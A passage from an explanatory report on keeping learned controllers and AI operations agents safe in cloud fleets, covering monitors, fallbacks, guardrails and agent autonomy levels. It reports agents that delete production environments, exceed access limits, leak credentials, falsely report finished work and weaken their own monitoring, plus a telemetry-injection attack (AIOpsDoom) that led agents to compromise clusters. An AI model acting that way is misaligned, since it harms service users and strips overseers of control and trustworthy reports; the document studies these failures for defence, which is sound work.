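A limit of 1% gives engineers almost four weeks to find a fault, but the company waits six weeks for capacity it could have used. If demand changes every month, the controller may never catch up with it. Networks have a similar problem. Each of Google's cluster networks undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues warn that strict rate limits can delay important updates. Google therefore adjusts its limits for each type of operation and makes some exceptions where a mistake would affect only a few machines.

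Even a tight rate limit cannot stop harm that builds up through many permitted changes. Google had some rate limiting in place during most of the outages that Liu and colleagues studied. In what they call "slow wrecks", the network got worse with each change until it failed.

Their remedy is to limit which states the system may enter, as well as how fast it may change. Most parts of the network have four independent groups of equipment, three of which can carry the load. Before a program changes any equipment, it must submit a request to move traffic off that equipment, and the request has to wait if too little capacity would remain. Equipment that has failed on its own also counts as missing. A similar rule for quotas could block all further cuts while more than 40 services have less than 11% to spare, however slowly they reached that point.

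Rate limiting works only while the measurements are sound. In one incident, a planning error led Google's software to decommission many live switches. The programs that would have detected lost traffic were on machines behind those switches, and the monitoring system had removed them too. Liu and colleagues concluded that rate limiting would not have stopped the changes, because there was no longer any signal of harm.

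Rules also go out of date. Google's reliability engineers describe a period when more than a thousand changes a day affected the systems their cluster-installation scripts had to configure. In one case, engineers set up a large cluster for Bigtable, a Google database, that left the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automated process that treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data wiped the whole cluster. Google still had other copies of the data. A constraint service with the rule "wipe a machine only if its first disk is unused" would have approved every wipe. The quota floor of 112 cores would fail in the same way once the service's peak grew past it, so each floor needs an owner and a review date.

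People can also get used to bypassing limits. Twitter's service lets cluster owners forbid maintenance for a period, but an emergency flag in the request overrides the ban. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend an audited emergency route, and they count how often engineers use it when there is no emergency. If engineers override the same rule every week, a reviewer needs to find out whether the rule is wrong or the engineers have stopped taking it seriously.

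The risk of an outage also grows with the number of people who can override a limit. Czapiński and Wolafka calculate that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so is less than 1.4% in a team of 14 but more than 75% among 1,400 engineers. The company could allow only the on-call engineers to override quota limits, and should never give the controller that permission.

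The emergency route must also work when people need it. Google keeps separate tools for changing its networks when the control programs are unavailable. Engineers seldom use these tools, so bugs can go unnoticed until an emergency. Google therefore tests them regularly on a small scale and reuses as much of its everyday software in them as it can.

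## Detecting bad data and bad models, and handing control back

A limit stops a wrong quota from doing too much harm at once, but it does not show operators when the controller has started to go wrong. To detect that, they have to check the readings that reach the model, the model's accuracy, and what happens to the services afterwards. They also need a simpler system that can take over when a check fails, as the backup rules did in Google's cooling system.

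### How telemetry misleads a controller

In a fleet of millions of machines, measurement fails in many ways. Wang and colleagues mention misconfigured drivers and counters whose meaning differs between processor types or operating systems. A model will often go on learning and predicting from such data without reporting an error. The invented quota controller could meet five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example | Possible check |
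|---|---|---|
| Missing or late readings | One cluster's usage collector stops | Confirm that all ten collectors have reported recently |
| A counter changes its meaning | After an upgrade, a counter reports whole cores instead of half-core threads, so use seems to halve | Compare readings from before and after the upgrade under the same load |
| Drift | A redesigned service has sharper peaks than in the training data | Compare each forecast with later use |
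| The controller's own past actions | Use cannot rise above a quota that the controller has cut | Treat use at the limit as unmet demand |
| Manipulation | A team runs pointless work to keep its quota | Compare processor use with the number of users' requests |

Wrong values are hardest to catch when they are plausible. If one of ten collectors stops and the program that adds up usage counts the missing data as zero, a service's total falls by about 10%. Usage can also fall that much on a public holiday, so a check on the total would miss the error. Counting how many collectors reported data would reveal it.

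Drift is a gradual change in the relationship between the readings and the right decision. Comparing today's readings with the training data reveals some of it, but a comparison of averages would miss a service whose peaks grow while its average use stays the same. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) classes drift measures, a model's confidence and the number of times a safeguard is triggered as proxies rather than certificates.

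Wang and colleagues measured the damage from data distorted by a controller's own actions. They tested SmartHarvest, their program that lends out idle processor cores. When SmartHarvest kept readings from periods of full use, customers' 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose by up to 40%. When it discarded those readings, the increase was well under 10%.

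Discarding data would not be enough for quotas, because the controller would discard all its data on services that are always at their limits, which are the ones that most need larger quotas. Another Microsoft program, SmartMemory, measures a random 10% of memory regions as closely as it can and uses them to test its model. Similarly, the company could give 40 randomly chosen services generous quotas each day and compare the controller's forecasts with what those services use. This would take some extra capacity for 2% of the services.

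### Readings that someone has manipulated

Anyone who can send requests to a service can influence what its logs and counters record. The 2025 experiment AIOpsDoom tested whether attackers could use this against language-model agents that diagnose and repair faults. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that specially written requests left misleading entries in the telemetry, which led the agents to compromise their own clusters. A filter that took account of the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

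The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that much of the remaining evidence on such attacks comes from agents that do other kinds of work. It recommends checking signals against one another and confirming each claim with an independent measurement.

A quota model takes only numbers as input, so an attacker cannot give it written instructions, but people can still change the numbers. When a team runs pointless calculations to protect its quota, every reading is genuine. Digital signatures would not help, because they show only who sent a reading and that nobody altered it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the same problem in mobile networks, where a phone can accurately report a radio condition that its owner deliberately caused.

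### SOL: four checks and a clean-up

In 2022, Wang and colleagues built their checks into SOL (Safe On-node Learning), a framework for programs that learn on each server. The developer writes the functions for each task, and SOL runs them in two loops, one that learns and predicts and another that changes settings.

1. The learning loop collects readings, tests each one and keeps only those that pass.
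2. When it has enough valid readings, it updates the model and makes a prediction with an expiry time. If too few arrive in time, it sends a cautious default instead.
3. SOL regularly tests the model's accuracy. While the model is failing, SOL replaces its predictions with the default but lets it keep learning, so that it can recover.
4. The acting loop uses the latest prediction that has not expired. If none arrives within a set time, it takes a safe action.
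5. The acting loop also checks the effect on customers or the machine, whatever the state of the model. If the effect is bad, it reverses the harm and stops acting until the problem clears.
6. Operators can trigger a clean-up at any time, which stops the program and restores the machine to a clean state.

The learning and acting loops are separate because learning takes much more processor time. When customers' work leaves no processor time for learning, the acting loop can still return the machine to a safe setting. The clean-up works even if the program has crashed or hung, running it twice does no harm, and an engineer can trigger it without knowing how the program works.

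Wang and colleagues wrote three programs in SOL:

| | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the processor frequency | Lend out idle cores | Find data that can move to slower, cheaper memory |
| Data check | Is the reading physically possible? | Is it possible, and did the customer have idle cores? | Did the memory scan succeed? |
| Accuracy check | Has overclocking earned the expected reward over the last 10 seconds? | How often do predictions leave customers without idle cores? | How much memory use does the model miss in the random sample? |
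| Longest wait for a prediction | 5 seconds | 100 milliseconds | None, since data can stay where it is |
| Effect check | Is the processor busy enough to benefit? | How long do customers' programs wait for a core? | Do more than 20% of accesses go to slow memory? |
| Clean-up | Return to normal frequency | Return all cores | Move data back until the fast memory is full |

They then caused faults on purpose and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguards:

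| Program | Fault | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings impossible | Performance fell 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always chose the highest frequency | Power rose 268% | Power rose 18% |
| SmartOverclock | Prediction 30 seconds late | Power rose 36% | Power rose 3% |
| SmartHarvest | Prediction 1 second late as demand rose | Slowest responses took up to 30% longer | Effect up to three times smaller |
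| SmartMemory | Memory use that shifted rapidly | Met its target 66% of the time | Met its target 90% of the time |

In the 268% case, the server was running a program that spent its time waiting for the disk, so a faster processor could not help. The broken model wasted power until the accuracy check detected that overclocking was yielding a lower reward than normal speed would have. SmartOverclock keeps trying random frequencies even when it fails this check, which may explain part of the remaining 18%.

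In the SmartMemory test, a check on effects alone was not enough. The program recovered quickly from brief problems, but about 800 seconds in, the model stayed wrong for several rounds and recovery took minutes. The accuracy check prevented the same breach by blocking the bad predictions before they had any effect.

The data test was easier than detecting many real faults, because Wang and colleagues inserted impossible values, which a range check is bound to find. The usage figure in Google's rightsizer outage was wrong but possible, so a range check could have missed it. Wang and colleagues also ran every test on one server, with the kinds of faults that SOL targets.

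The safeguards took little code. SmartHarvest originally had 1,900 lines, and the SOL version with all of them had 1,990. Choosing the thresholds takes more effort, because developers have to decide in advance what could go wrong and how much harm is acceptable.

For the quota controller, the clean-up would stop the controller, restore the last quotas that an engineer approved, and prevent other software from restarting it. Reddit lacked that last protection when a package manager turned its autoscaler back on.

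### Guardrails that cover several controllers

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, object that SOL ties each check to one learning program, although some goals, such as fairness between customers' jobs, depend on several at once. They also think SOL leaves too much work to developers, who have to write every check themselves.

They propose guardrails for the operating system, the software that shares out a machine's processor, memory and disks. Each guardrail states a property that must hold, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The system then turns this short statement into a monitor automatically. They list six kinds of property, which would apply to quotas as follows:

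| Property | Example for quotas |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Reported use has the same range and spread as in training |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | A 1% change in use does not move a quota by 30% |
| Outputs are legal | The quotas in a cluster fit its capacity |
| Decisions are good enough | Services run short no more often than under a simple rule |
| The model is worth its cost | The freed capacity exceeds what the model uses |
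| The whole system stays fair and responsive | No service waits too long for processor time |

When a property no longer holds, the guardrail can record the details, switch to a simpler policy, start retraining, or slow down or stop other work to free resources. Recording suits early warnings such as drift. Stopping other work is drastic, and Saxena and colleagues would keep it for cases where switching policies is not feasible.

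The proposal's example is LinnOS, a learned program that predicts whether a flash disk will respond slowly, so that the request can go to another copy of the data. Once a second, a guardrail checks whether LinnOS has wrongly sent more than 5% of requests to a slow disk. When the rate rose above 5%, the guardrail turned the model off, and the average delay fell. This is a single demonstration, so the proposal has much less experimental support than SOL.

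Such monitors matter more in an operating system than in a chatbot. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, which describes the larger research project, points out that a person can often recognise a chatbot's wrong answer, while a wrong decision in the fast-running parts of an operating system can be catastrophic and hard to detect.

Guardrails can also conflict. Saxena and colleagues warn that preventing one violation may cause another, so that the system swings between the two. In the invented fleet, one guardrail might raise quotas because services are short of processor time, and another might cut those quotas because they no longer fit the cluster.

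A single check can cause a similar cycle if it hands control back too soon. Suppose the fallback restores larger quotas, the services recover, and the check passes again. If the learned controller resumes at once, it may make the same cuts. SOL's acting loop restarts as soon as it no longer detects the problem, which is reasonable for a frequency that changes every second. For quotas, the company could require an engineer to find the cause before the learned controller resumes.

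### Searching for a controller's worst cases

Engineers write guardrails for the failures they can think of. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes REGUARD, a system that searches for other failures and then adds corrections.

A search for the lowest score would mostly find conditions in which any controller would fail, such as a dead network link. REGUARD looks for avoidable failures instead. For each sequence of network conditions, it runs the learned controller and several established ones, and calculates:

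regret = best result of the established controllers − result of the learned controller

The search itself uses reinforcement learning, with regret as the reward, and operators can restrict it to conditions that could occur in their network.

Hè and colleagues tried it on three learned controllers: Pensieve, which chooses video quality; Sage, which decides how fast to send data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. They found conditions in which the controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. In one example, when a fast link occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that it delivered 94% less data than an ordinary controller.

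Park's failure is the most relevant to a data-centre fleet. On normal workloads, Park sent 5.6% of jobs to one slow server. When many small jobs followed a burst of large ones, it sent 76.3% there, even though at least one fast server was idle when it made 98% of its decisions. Average results on normal workloads had barely shown this flaw.

REGUARD compares the learned controller's decisions with those of the established controller that did better, and turns the differences into short rules. One rule requires Park to choose among the underused fast servers when a small job arrives, the slow server has a backlog and a fast server has room. When no rule applies, the learned controller acts as usual.

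The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the gaps, and performance under normal conditions stayed the same or improved slightly, whereas retraining on the difficult cases often made it worse. Hè and colleagues then searched again for conditions that the corrected controllers handled badly. After three rounds, the gap for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%.

The search cannot rule out a worse case. Hè and colleagues show that the worst gap exceeds the one they found by at most ε + δ, where ε is how far the search falls short and δ is how far the best established controller falls short of the ideal one. Operators will rarely know either number exactly. The tests used simulators for Pensieve and Park and an emulated network for Sage, so they do not show how the rules would perform in production.

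For quotas, the established controllers could be a fixed quota and a moving window like Autopilot's. The search might find that the learned controller cuts quotas too far after a quiet holiday week, and a rule could then forbid such cuts. But REGUARD's rules use the same readings as the controller, so a faulty usage feed could cause errors in both.

### When a monitor and a fallback can protect the fleet

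SOL and the guardrail that turns off LinnOS follow a pattern from control engineering. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. An unverified controller runs the system while a monitor tracks how close the system is to danger. When it gets too close, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. Aerospace engineers have since applied the pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

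In principle, engineers can then retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, because the argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that nobody seems to have stated the precise conditions under which this holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. So a company should not assume that a monitor approved for one version of the quota model will work for the next.

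The monitor has to act while the system can still recover. Al-Eryani separates three sets of states. In the safe set, nothing is wrong yet. In the recoverable set, which may be smaller, the fallback can still keep the system safe. In the trigger set, which must lie within the recoverable set, the monitor leaves the learned controller alone. If the monitor waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, it may be too late to recover.

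For quotas, the point at which to switch follows from a short calculation:

spare cores needed = growth in demand per minute × minutes from the reading to the restored quota

Suppose a service's demand grows by 2 cores a minute each morning. Readings are 5 minutes old when they arrive, the monitor waits another 5 minutes for a second reading to confirm the first, and restoring the quota takes 2 minutes. Demand grows by 24 cores during those 12 minutes, so the monitor's trigger must be set at 24 spare cores. When only 4 spare cores remain, even an immediate order to restore the quota would take effect just as they ran out. The learned controller therefore cannot safely reclaim those 24 cores. A faster monitor would need a smaller reserve, so the controller could reclaim more.

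More elaborate monitors predict where the system could go next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that do this in real time and use the predictions to decide when to switch control. These methods need a good model of the system. Engineers can often write one for an aircraft, but Saxena and colleagues consider it difficult for an operating system, and it is probably harder still for a fleet running thousands of changing services.

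The fallback must also be able to reach a safe state. Al-Eryani requires it to have more control over the system than the learned controller has, because otherwise it could not undo the controller's actions. Some actions, such as erasing the only copy of a disk, are irreversible, so a monitor has to block them beforehand.

Restoring quotas works only if the capacity is available. Suppose the controller has freed the equivalent of 5,000 machines and the company has filled them with other work. If a faulty feed casts doubt on all 2,000 quotas at once, the fallback needs all 5,000 machines back within minutes. The company could limit those machines to jobs it can stop at short notice. SmartMemory's clean-up has the same weakness, because it can move data back only until the fast memory is full.

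### When an attacker controls some of the readings

The monitor also depends on measurements, and Al-Eryani worked out how many an attacker can control before the monitor fails. Suppose three meters each measure how much processor time a service needs. If an attacker controls one, the other two still agree, and the monitor can ignore the third. With only two meters, if one reads 60 cores and the other reads 100, the monitor cannot identify which reading is false.

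Real measurements differ from one another and change over time, but the condition is similar. If an attacker controls up to *q* measurements, the monitor can keep the system safe without needless interruptions only if, after any 2*q* measurements are removed, it could still detect any danger from the rest. The number is 2*q* because the attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one look the same by falsifying a different set of *q* measurements in each.

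Al-Eryani proves that this condition is also sufficient when honest readings contain no noise. With noise, a cautious monitor can leave the learned controller running throughout its permitted range only if:

γ ≥ 2v ÷ (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the largest total noise over the period the monitor examines, τ is the level at which it switches, and τ₀ is the highest level at which the learned controller should still run. The margin γ measures how strongly a change in safety shows up in the remaining readings. Noisier readings therefore require a wider gap between normal operation and the switch.

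When the condition fails, the monitor can still protect the system by assuming the worst case that fits the readings. If the meters show 60 and 100 cores, it assumes 100 and blocks the cut. An attacker can then stop the learned controller from saving anything, but cannot make it starve the service. In a simulated attack on a network of six mobile cells, a monitor that accepted a single estimate chosen by the attacker never switched, and the load deviation reached almost 53 times the overload limit. A monitor that assumed the worst case switched in time and kept the peak at 58% of the limit.

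Measurements that an attacker cannot influence help most. The simulated network had six measurements from phones and a few counters inside the base stations. With two counters, it could tolerate one false phone measurement, and with three it could tolerate six, because the counters alone were enough to determine the network's state. These numbers come from a simplified mathematical model of a mobile network and do not carry over to a data centre, so a company would have to calculate which trusted measurements its own monitor needs.

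### The London power failure

Fixed rules are just as vulnerable to bad sensing. On 20 October 2026, a power failure at a London data centre disrupted Google's cloud services for more than six hours. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports that the outage affected several financial firms and public-sector websites, and Haranas names Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among them.

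The site normally received electricity through two feeds, A and B. If both failed, batteries would carry the load for about five minutes while an automatic controller started the diesel generators. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), engineers had opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs after a generator test on 14 October, so the whole site depended on feed A. At 06:53, an underground cable fault cut off feed A.

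The generators did not start because the controller measured the voltage on the utility's side of each breaker without checking whether the breaker was closed. Feed B still had voltage up to the open breaker, so the controller registered a healthy supply even though no power was reaching the building. The batteries ran out, and the servers lost power at 07:00.

A backup controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors as the first, so it made the same mistake. *GURU* describes a similar concern in nuclear power, where experience with digital controls suggests that common-cause failures come mainly from software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to build the copies differently.

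Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the false reading blocked that as well. A safe state had existed throughout, but the batteries ran out before staff could move the site to a standby supply. Power from that supply returned at 07:54, 61 minutes after the fault.

The failure also affected zones that still had power, because work moved there suddenly and some shared control programs depended on the failed zone. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised customers during the outage to move affected work elsewhere if they could. According to the later report, some attempts failed for lack of capacity. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual machines were working again.

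Google Cloud has changed the controller to check both the voltage and the breaker's position, and has tested the generators under full load. Staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift, including the manual steps they must complete before the batteries run out. Google also planned to check similar controllers at other sites and to have a second team validate the control code for new ones.

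The quota controller's monitor would repeat the London mistake if it relied only on the same usage feed as the controller. It should also use a separate measurement, such as response times recorded by the load balancers. Engineers must also be able to restore quotas while the usage feed is still wrong, even if the quota system has not detected a fault.

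## AI agents that run operational commands

A monitor can check the quota controller's outputs against a floor or a daily limit because each output is one number for one service. A language-model agent has no such fixed outputs. It issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it treats the task as finished. Operators mainly want such agents for incidents, where the agents might restart programs, move traffic or undo a software release.

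### Why an agent is harder to bound

If the invented company gives an agent 30 tools, such as one that restarts a program and one that drains a cluster, the agent could make about 24 million different sequences of five calls. Each call also needs a target, which adds more combinations, so there are too many for anyone to test.

Checking each command separately is not enough, because a command's safety can depend on what else is happening in the fleet. In a fleet of ten clusters at 85% load, draining one is safe, but draining a second overloads the rest. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) write in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that returning a service to its previous version is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* calls this kind of failure a "wrong change at the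 wrong time" and recommends defining the permitted actions before anything else.

Permissions make the problem worse, because an agent that an engineer starts from her own terminal can often do whatever she can do. She may have permission to erase machines in all ten clusters, which she uses twice a year and with great care. The agent gets the same permission even if its task is to raise one service's quota.

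An agent may also reach its goal by a method that nobody thought to block. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to find out why a program was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found production secrets in a file and used them in a command that exposed them to outside logs. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

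A rule such as "do not erase disks" needs to be enforced at the disks, because blocking one erase command leaves an agent free to erase them by any other method.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had caused the outage. The fullest summary of that report is The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

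According to Amazon employees, engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make certain changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required. Employees also described a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

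Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before every action. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

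The two accounts are largely compatible, since a harmful deletion requires both a decision to delete and permission to do it. But they lead to different precautions.

If the access controls were at fault, the remedy is a narrower role and a second approver, which would also protect production from careless engineers and faulty scripts. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. If the agent's choice was also at fault, a correct role is not enough, because an agent can do harm with permissions it needs. For example, an agent allowed to restart a service could restart every copy at once. The company would also have to limit how much a single action can affect, preview each action, and test the agent's choices in realistic incidents.

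Deleting and rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a test environment that nobody is using, but in production it makes the service unavailable until the rebuild is complete. An experienced engineer would probably hesitate for that reason, even with permission. Amazon is correct that the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action, but that leaves open whether an agent would do it more often. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it published no error rates.

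The role's permissions are still the first thing to fix, because a role that cannot delete production prevents the deletion whether a person or an agent chooses it. Kiro's default request for authorisation evidently did not prevent the outage. It is unclear from either account whether the engineer approved the deletion, which would be a failure of human review, or had configured Kiro to act without asking, which would mean that no review took place.

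Commercial pressure may have played a part. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a commentator with strong opinions, accuses the company of pushing AI tools on its staff and then blaming them for failing to supervise the tools. He also reports on a later set of outages on Amazon's shopping site. By Amazon's own account, an engineer in one of them had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from outdated internal documents. Removing the agent's write access would not have prevented that outage.

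### Failures in ordinary use

One outage cannot show how agents usually go wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for patterns in 16,586 public reports that users of 13 coding models had filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used language models to filter the reports, checked the remaining ones by hand and confirmed 547 safety failures, all in normal use rather than under attack. An incident can count under more than one heading:

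| What the agent did | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 (40%) | Changed a configuration file after the user had forbidden changes to existing code |
| Destroyed data, code or files | 134 (24%) | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 (18%) | Left its permitted directory and changed files elsewhere |
| Reported work it had not done | 86 (16%) | Said it had reversed a change that was still in place |

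Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents (60%) high or critical in severity. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Operations agents do much the same work on live services.

These figures don't give failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Users are also more likely to report a deleted project than a small annoyance. Most of the incidents date from 2025, so newer models may fail less often or in other ways. Reports of agents losing track of earlier instructions or the state of a project had already fallen from 22 in September 2025 to 7 in December.

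The first and last rows of the table are still useful to a reviewer. An agent may cut a quota below 112 cores even if it has been told never to, so the quota system has to block the cut. When the agent reports that it has restored a quota, the company should check the value in the quota system rather than rely on the report.

### Google's five levels of autonomy

Google's design for operations agents, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, enforces limits outside the agent. It starts with a scale of autonomy levels, which grade how much a system may do without human approval:

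| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Manages incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3, high | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| L4, full | AI | AI | AI | AI |

An L3 agent acts without approval only in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, an agent would also plan a series of actions, watch their effects, and reverse them or try something else until the service was stable. Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical one because people no longer approve changes in real time. An agent can move to L3 for one type of incident at a time, and only after it has repeatedly matched actions that human experts have verified.

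Agents at every level have their own identities and only temporary permissions. The identity lets systems recognise an agent and block any action that Google reserves for people. A permanent record shows what each agent did. Under this arrangement, an agent like Kiro would not have inherited an engineer's overly broad role, although someone could still give the agent's own role too many permissions.

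Google also requires every system that agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's result and blast radius without changing anything. Agents have their own rate limits, and automatic circuit breakers stop any agent that gets stuck in a loop. No single tool may be capable of taking down production, whether an agent or a person is using it.

### Separating diagnosis from action

Google gives the diagnosis and the action to different programs. AI Operator investigates an alert and proposes what to do. The Actuation Agent, also called Actus, checks the proposal and carries it out. Despite its name, its job is to apply fixed checks, much as Google's older constraint service does for maintenance. An incident proceeds as follows:

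1. AI Operator receives the alert and runs several investigations in parallel. It forms and tests explanations, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents.
2. It selects a mitigation, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, from a list of tools that the Actuation Agent makes available.
3. The Actuation Agent turns the proposal into an exact plan and performs a dry run. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress.
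4. If the agent has requested L3 and the checks find nothing unusual, the Actuation Agent carries out the plan. If the risk is elevated or production looks abnormal, it downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval.
5. The Actuation Agent checks whether the action succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period and, if the incident continues, investigates again and proposes something else.
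6. If AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its limits, it calls an engineer and hands over the record of its investigation.

Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action under way, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across the whole fleet.

AI Operator currently needs approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents. The command-line assistant that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas demonstrate is more restricted. It selects from tools with fixed input types instead of writing its own scripts, and an engineer must confirm every change. Similarly, in *AOI* (2026), a research system for diagnosing cloud faults, one component can only read from the system, and another makes changes through a controlled gate.

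Suppose an agent in the invented fleet finds that a service in one cluster is 30 cores short and proposes to raise its quota by 30. The dry run shows that the cluster has only 20 cores free, so the checking program can reject the plan. The main strength of the design is that this check doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning or on whether its diagnosis was right.

A dry run describes the system at one moment. If another program takes the free cores a minute later, the plan is out of date, as the old plan was in the DynamoDB outage. The check therefore has to be repeated or the capacity reserved. A dry run may also predict which machines an action will touch but miss the retries and overload that follow. The Red Button can stop an action halfway, for example after a cluster has lost its traffic but before its replacement is ready, and engineers then have to finish or undo the action by hand.

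The automatic downgrade also sends the most work to people when they are busiest. Losing a cluster might set off alerts for 200 services in ten minutes. If the agent proposes an action for each and the checking program downgrades them all, the on-call engineer gets a request every three seconds. The company would need to group these requests and decide in advance what happens to any that go unanswered. For most actions, the safer default is to do nothing, but a service short of processor time may need its old quota back immediately.

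### Results for advice and results for action

Google's published gains come from tools that inform engineers, who still decide what to do, rather than from autonomous action. Its 10% and 44% reductions in the time to bring incidents under control came from AI-written hypotheses and automatically assembled dashboards. Another tool, Detectr, looks for signs of outages in users' complaints and has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

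Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents, but not how often it was right, how many actions it took without approval, or whether any of them did harm. They show one incident that it diagnosed and resolved correctly and one in which it did neither. In the failed case, another language model criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a detailed plan for improving it, which may help the next version but does not show how common such failures are.

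Evidence for autonomous action is scarce elsewhere too. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) classified 22 language-model systems by what they did in evaluations rather than by what their developers intended. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and only two could make changes. The evidence for one of those two was a user study, and for the other, tests in interactive environments. Neither had been tested in a controlled production comparison that measured both recovery and harm. Zhao and colleagues treat deployment as evidence that people use a system, not that it improves outcomes, and by that standard "thousands of incidents" would show only that a system is used.

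*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports much stronger results for autonomous action. Malik works in networking at Microsoft Azure and describes a system running at "a major cloud provider". One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth verifies the result and reverses the change if the repair failed. The system blocks any action whose predicted blast radius is too large.

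The system resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, in minutes rather than hours. It acted needlessly in less than 5% of cases, and none of these actions had an effect customers could see. No autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

Malik does not give the numbers needed to judge these results:

| Reported | Withheld |
|---|---|
| More than 90% of well-understood incidents resolved | How many incidents there were, and what share of all incidents they made up |
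| Resolution about 100 times faster | The actual times before and after |
| Automatic reversal in a "small percentage" of attempts | The percentage |
| Promotion to a higher level after sustained good performance | The thresholds and the length of the trial |
| Deployment across a large network | The number of devices |

The number of incidents matters most. An agent that harms customers once in 100 actions has about a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without harming anyone, and practically no chance of completing 10,000. A record with no visible harm is therefore weak evidence of a lower harm rate after 100 actions, but strong evidence after 10,000. Selection may also explain part of the improvement in speed. If the agents handle the simple incidents and the earlier average included the difficult ones, the time per incident would fall even if the agents were no faster than people.

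Malik's scale also has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, but they differ from Google's. An L2 agent at Google must wait for approval before it acts, while an agent at Malik's level 2 acts first and a person reviews the action afterwards. A reviewer who sees only "level 2" in a proposal cannot tell whether the agent would need approval before acting.

The two designs could complement each other. Google's Actuation Agent downgrades a single request when the current risk is high. Malik's system lowers an agent's level for a whole type of incident after too many failures, and can return the entire system to only giving advice. It also requires several separate runs of language models to agree on critical decisions. This agreement check should catch random errors, but if the runs all read the same misleading log, they may agree on the wrong action, much as the two London power controllers did.

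### Who takes over when an agent fails

Both designs send the hardest incidents to people. There is disagreement about whether people will be ready for them.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to design the limits, assemble the verified examples and supervise the agents. According to Hochstein's summary, Boris Tane would go further and have agents respond first to every alert, and give them a tool to call a person when they meet something new. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

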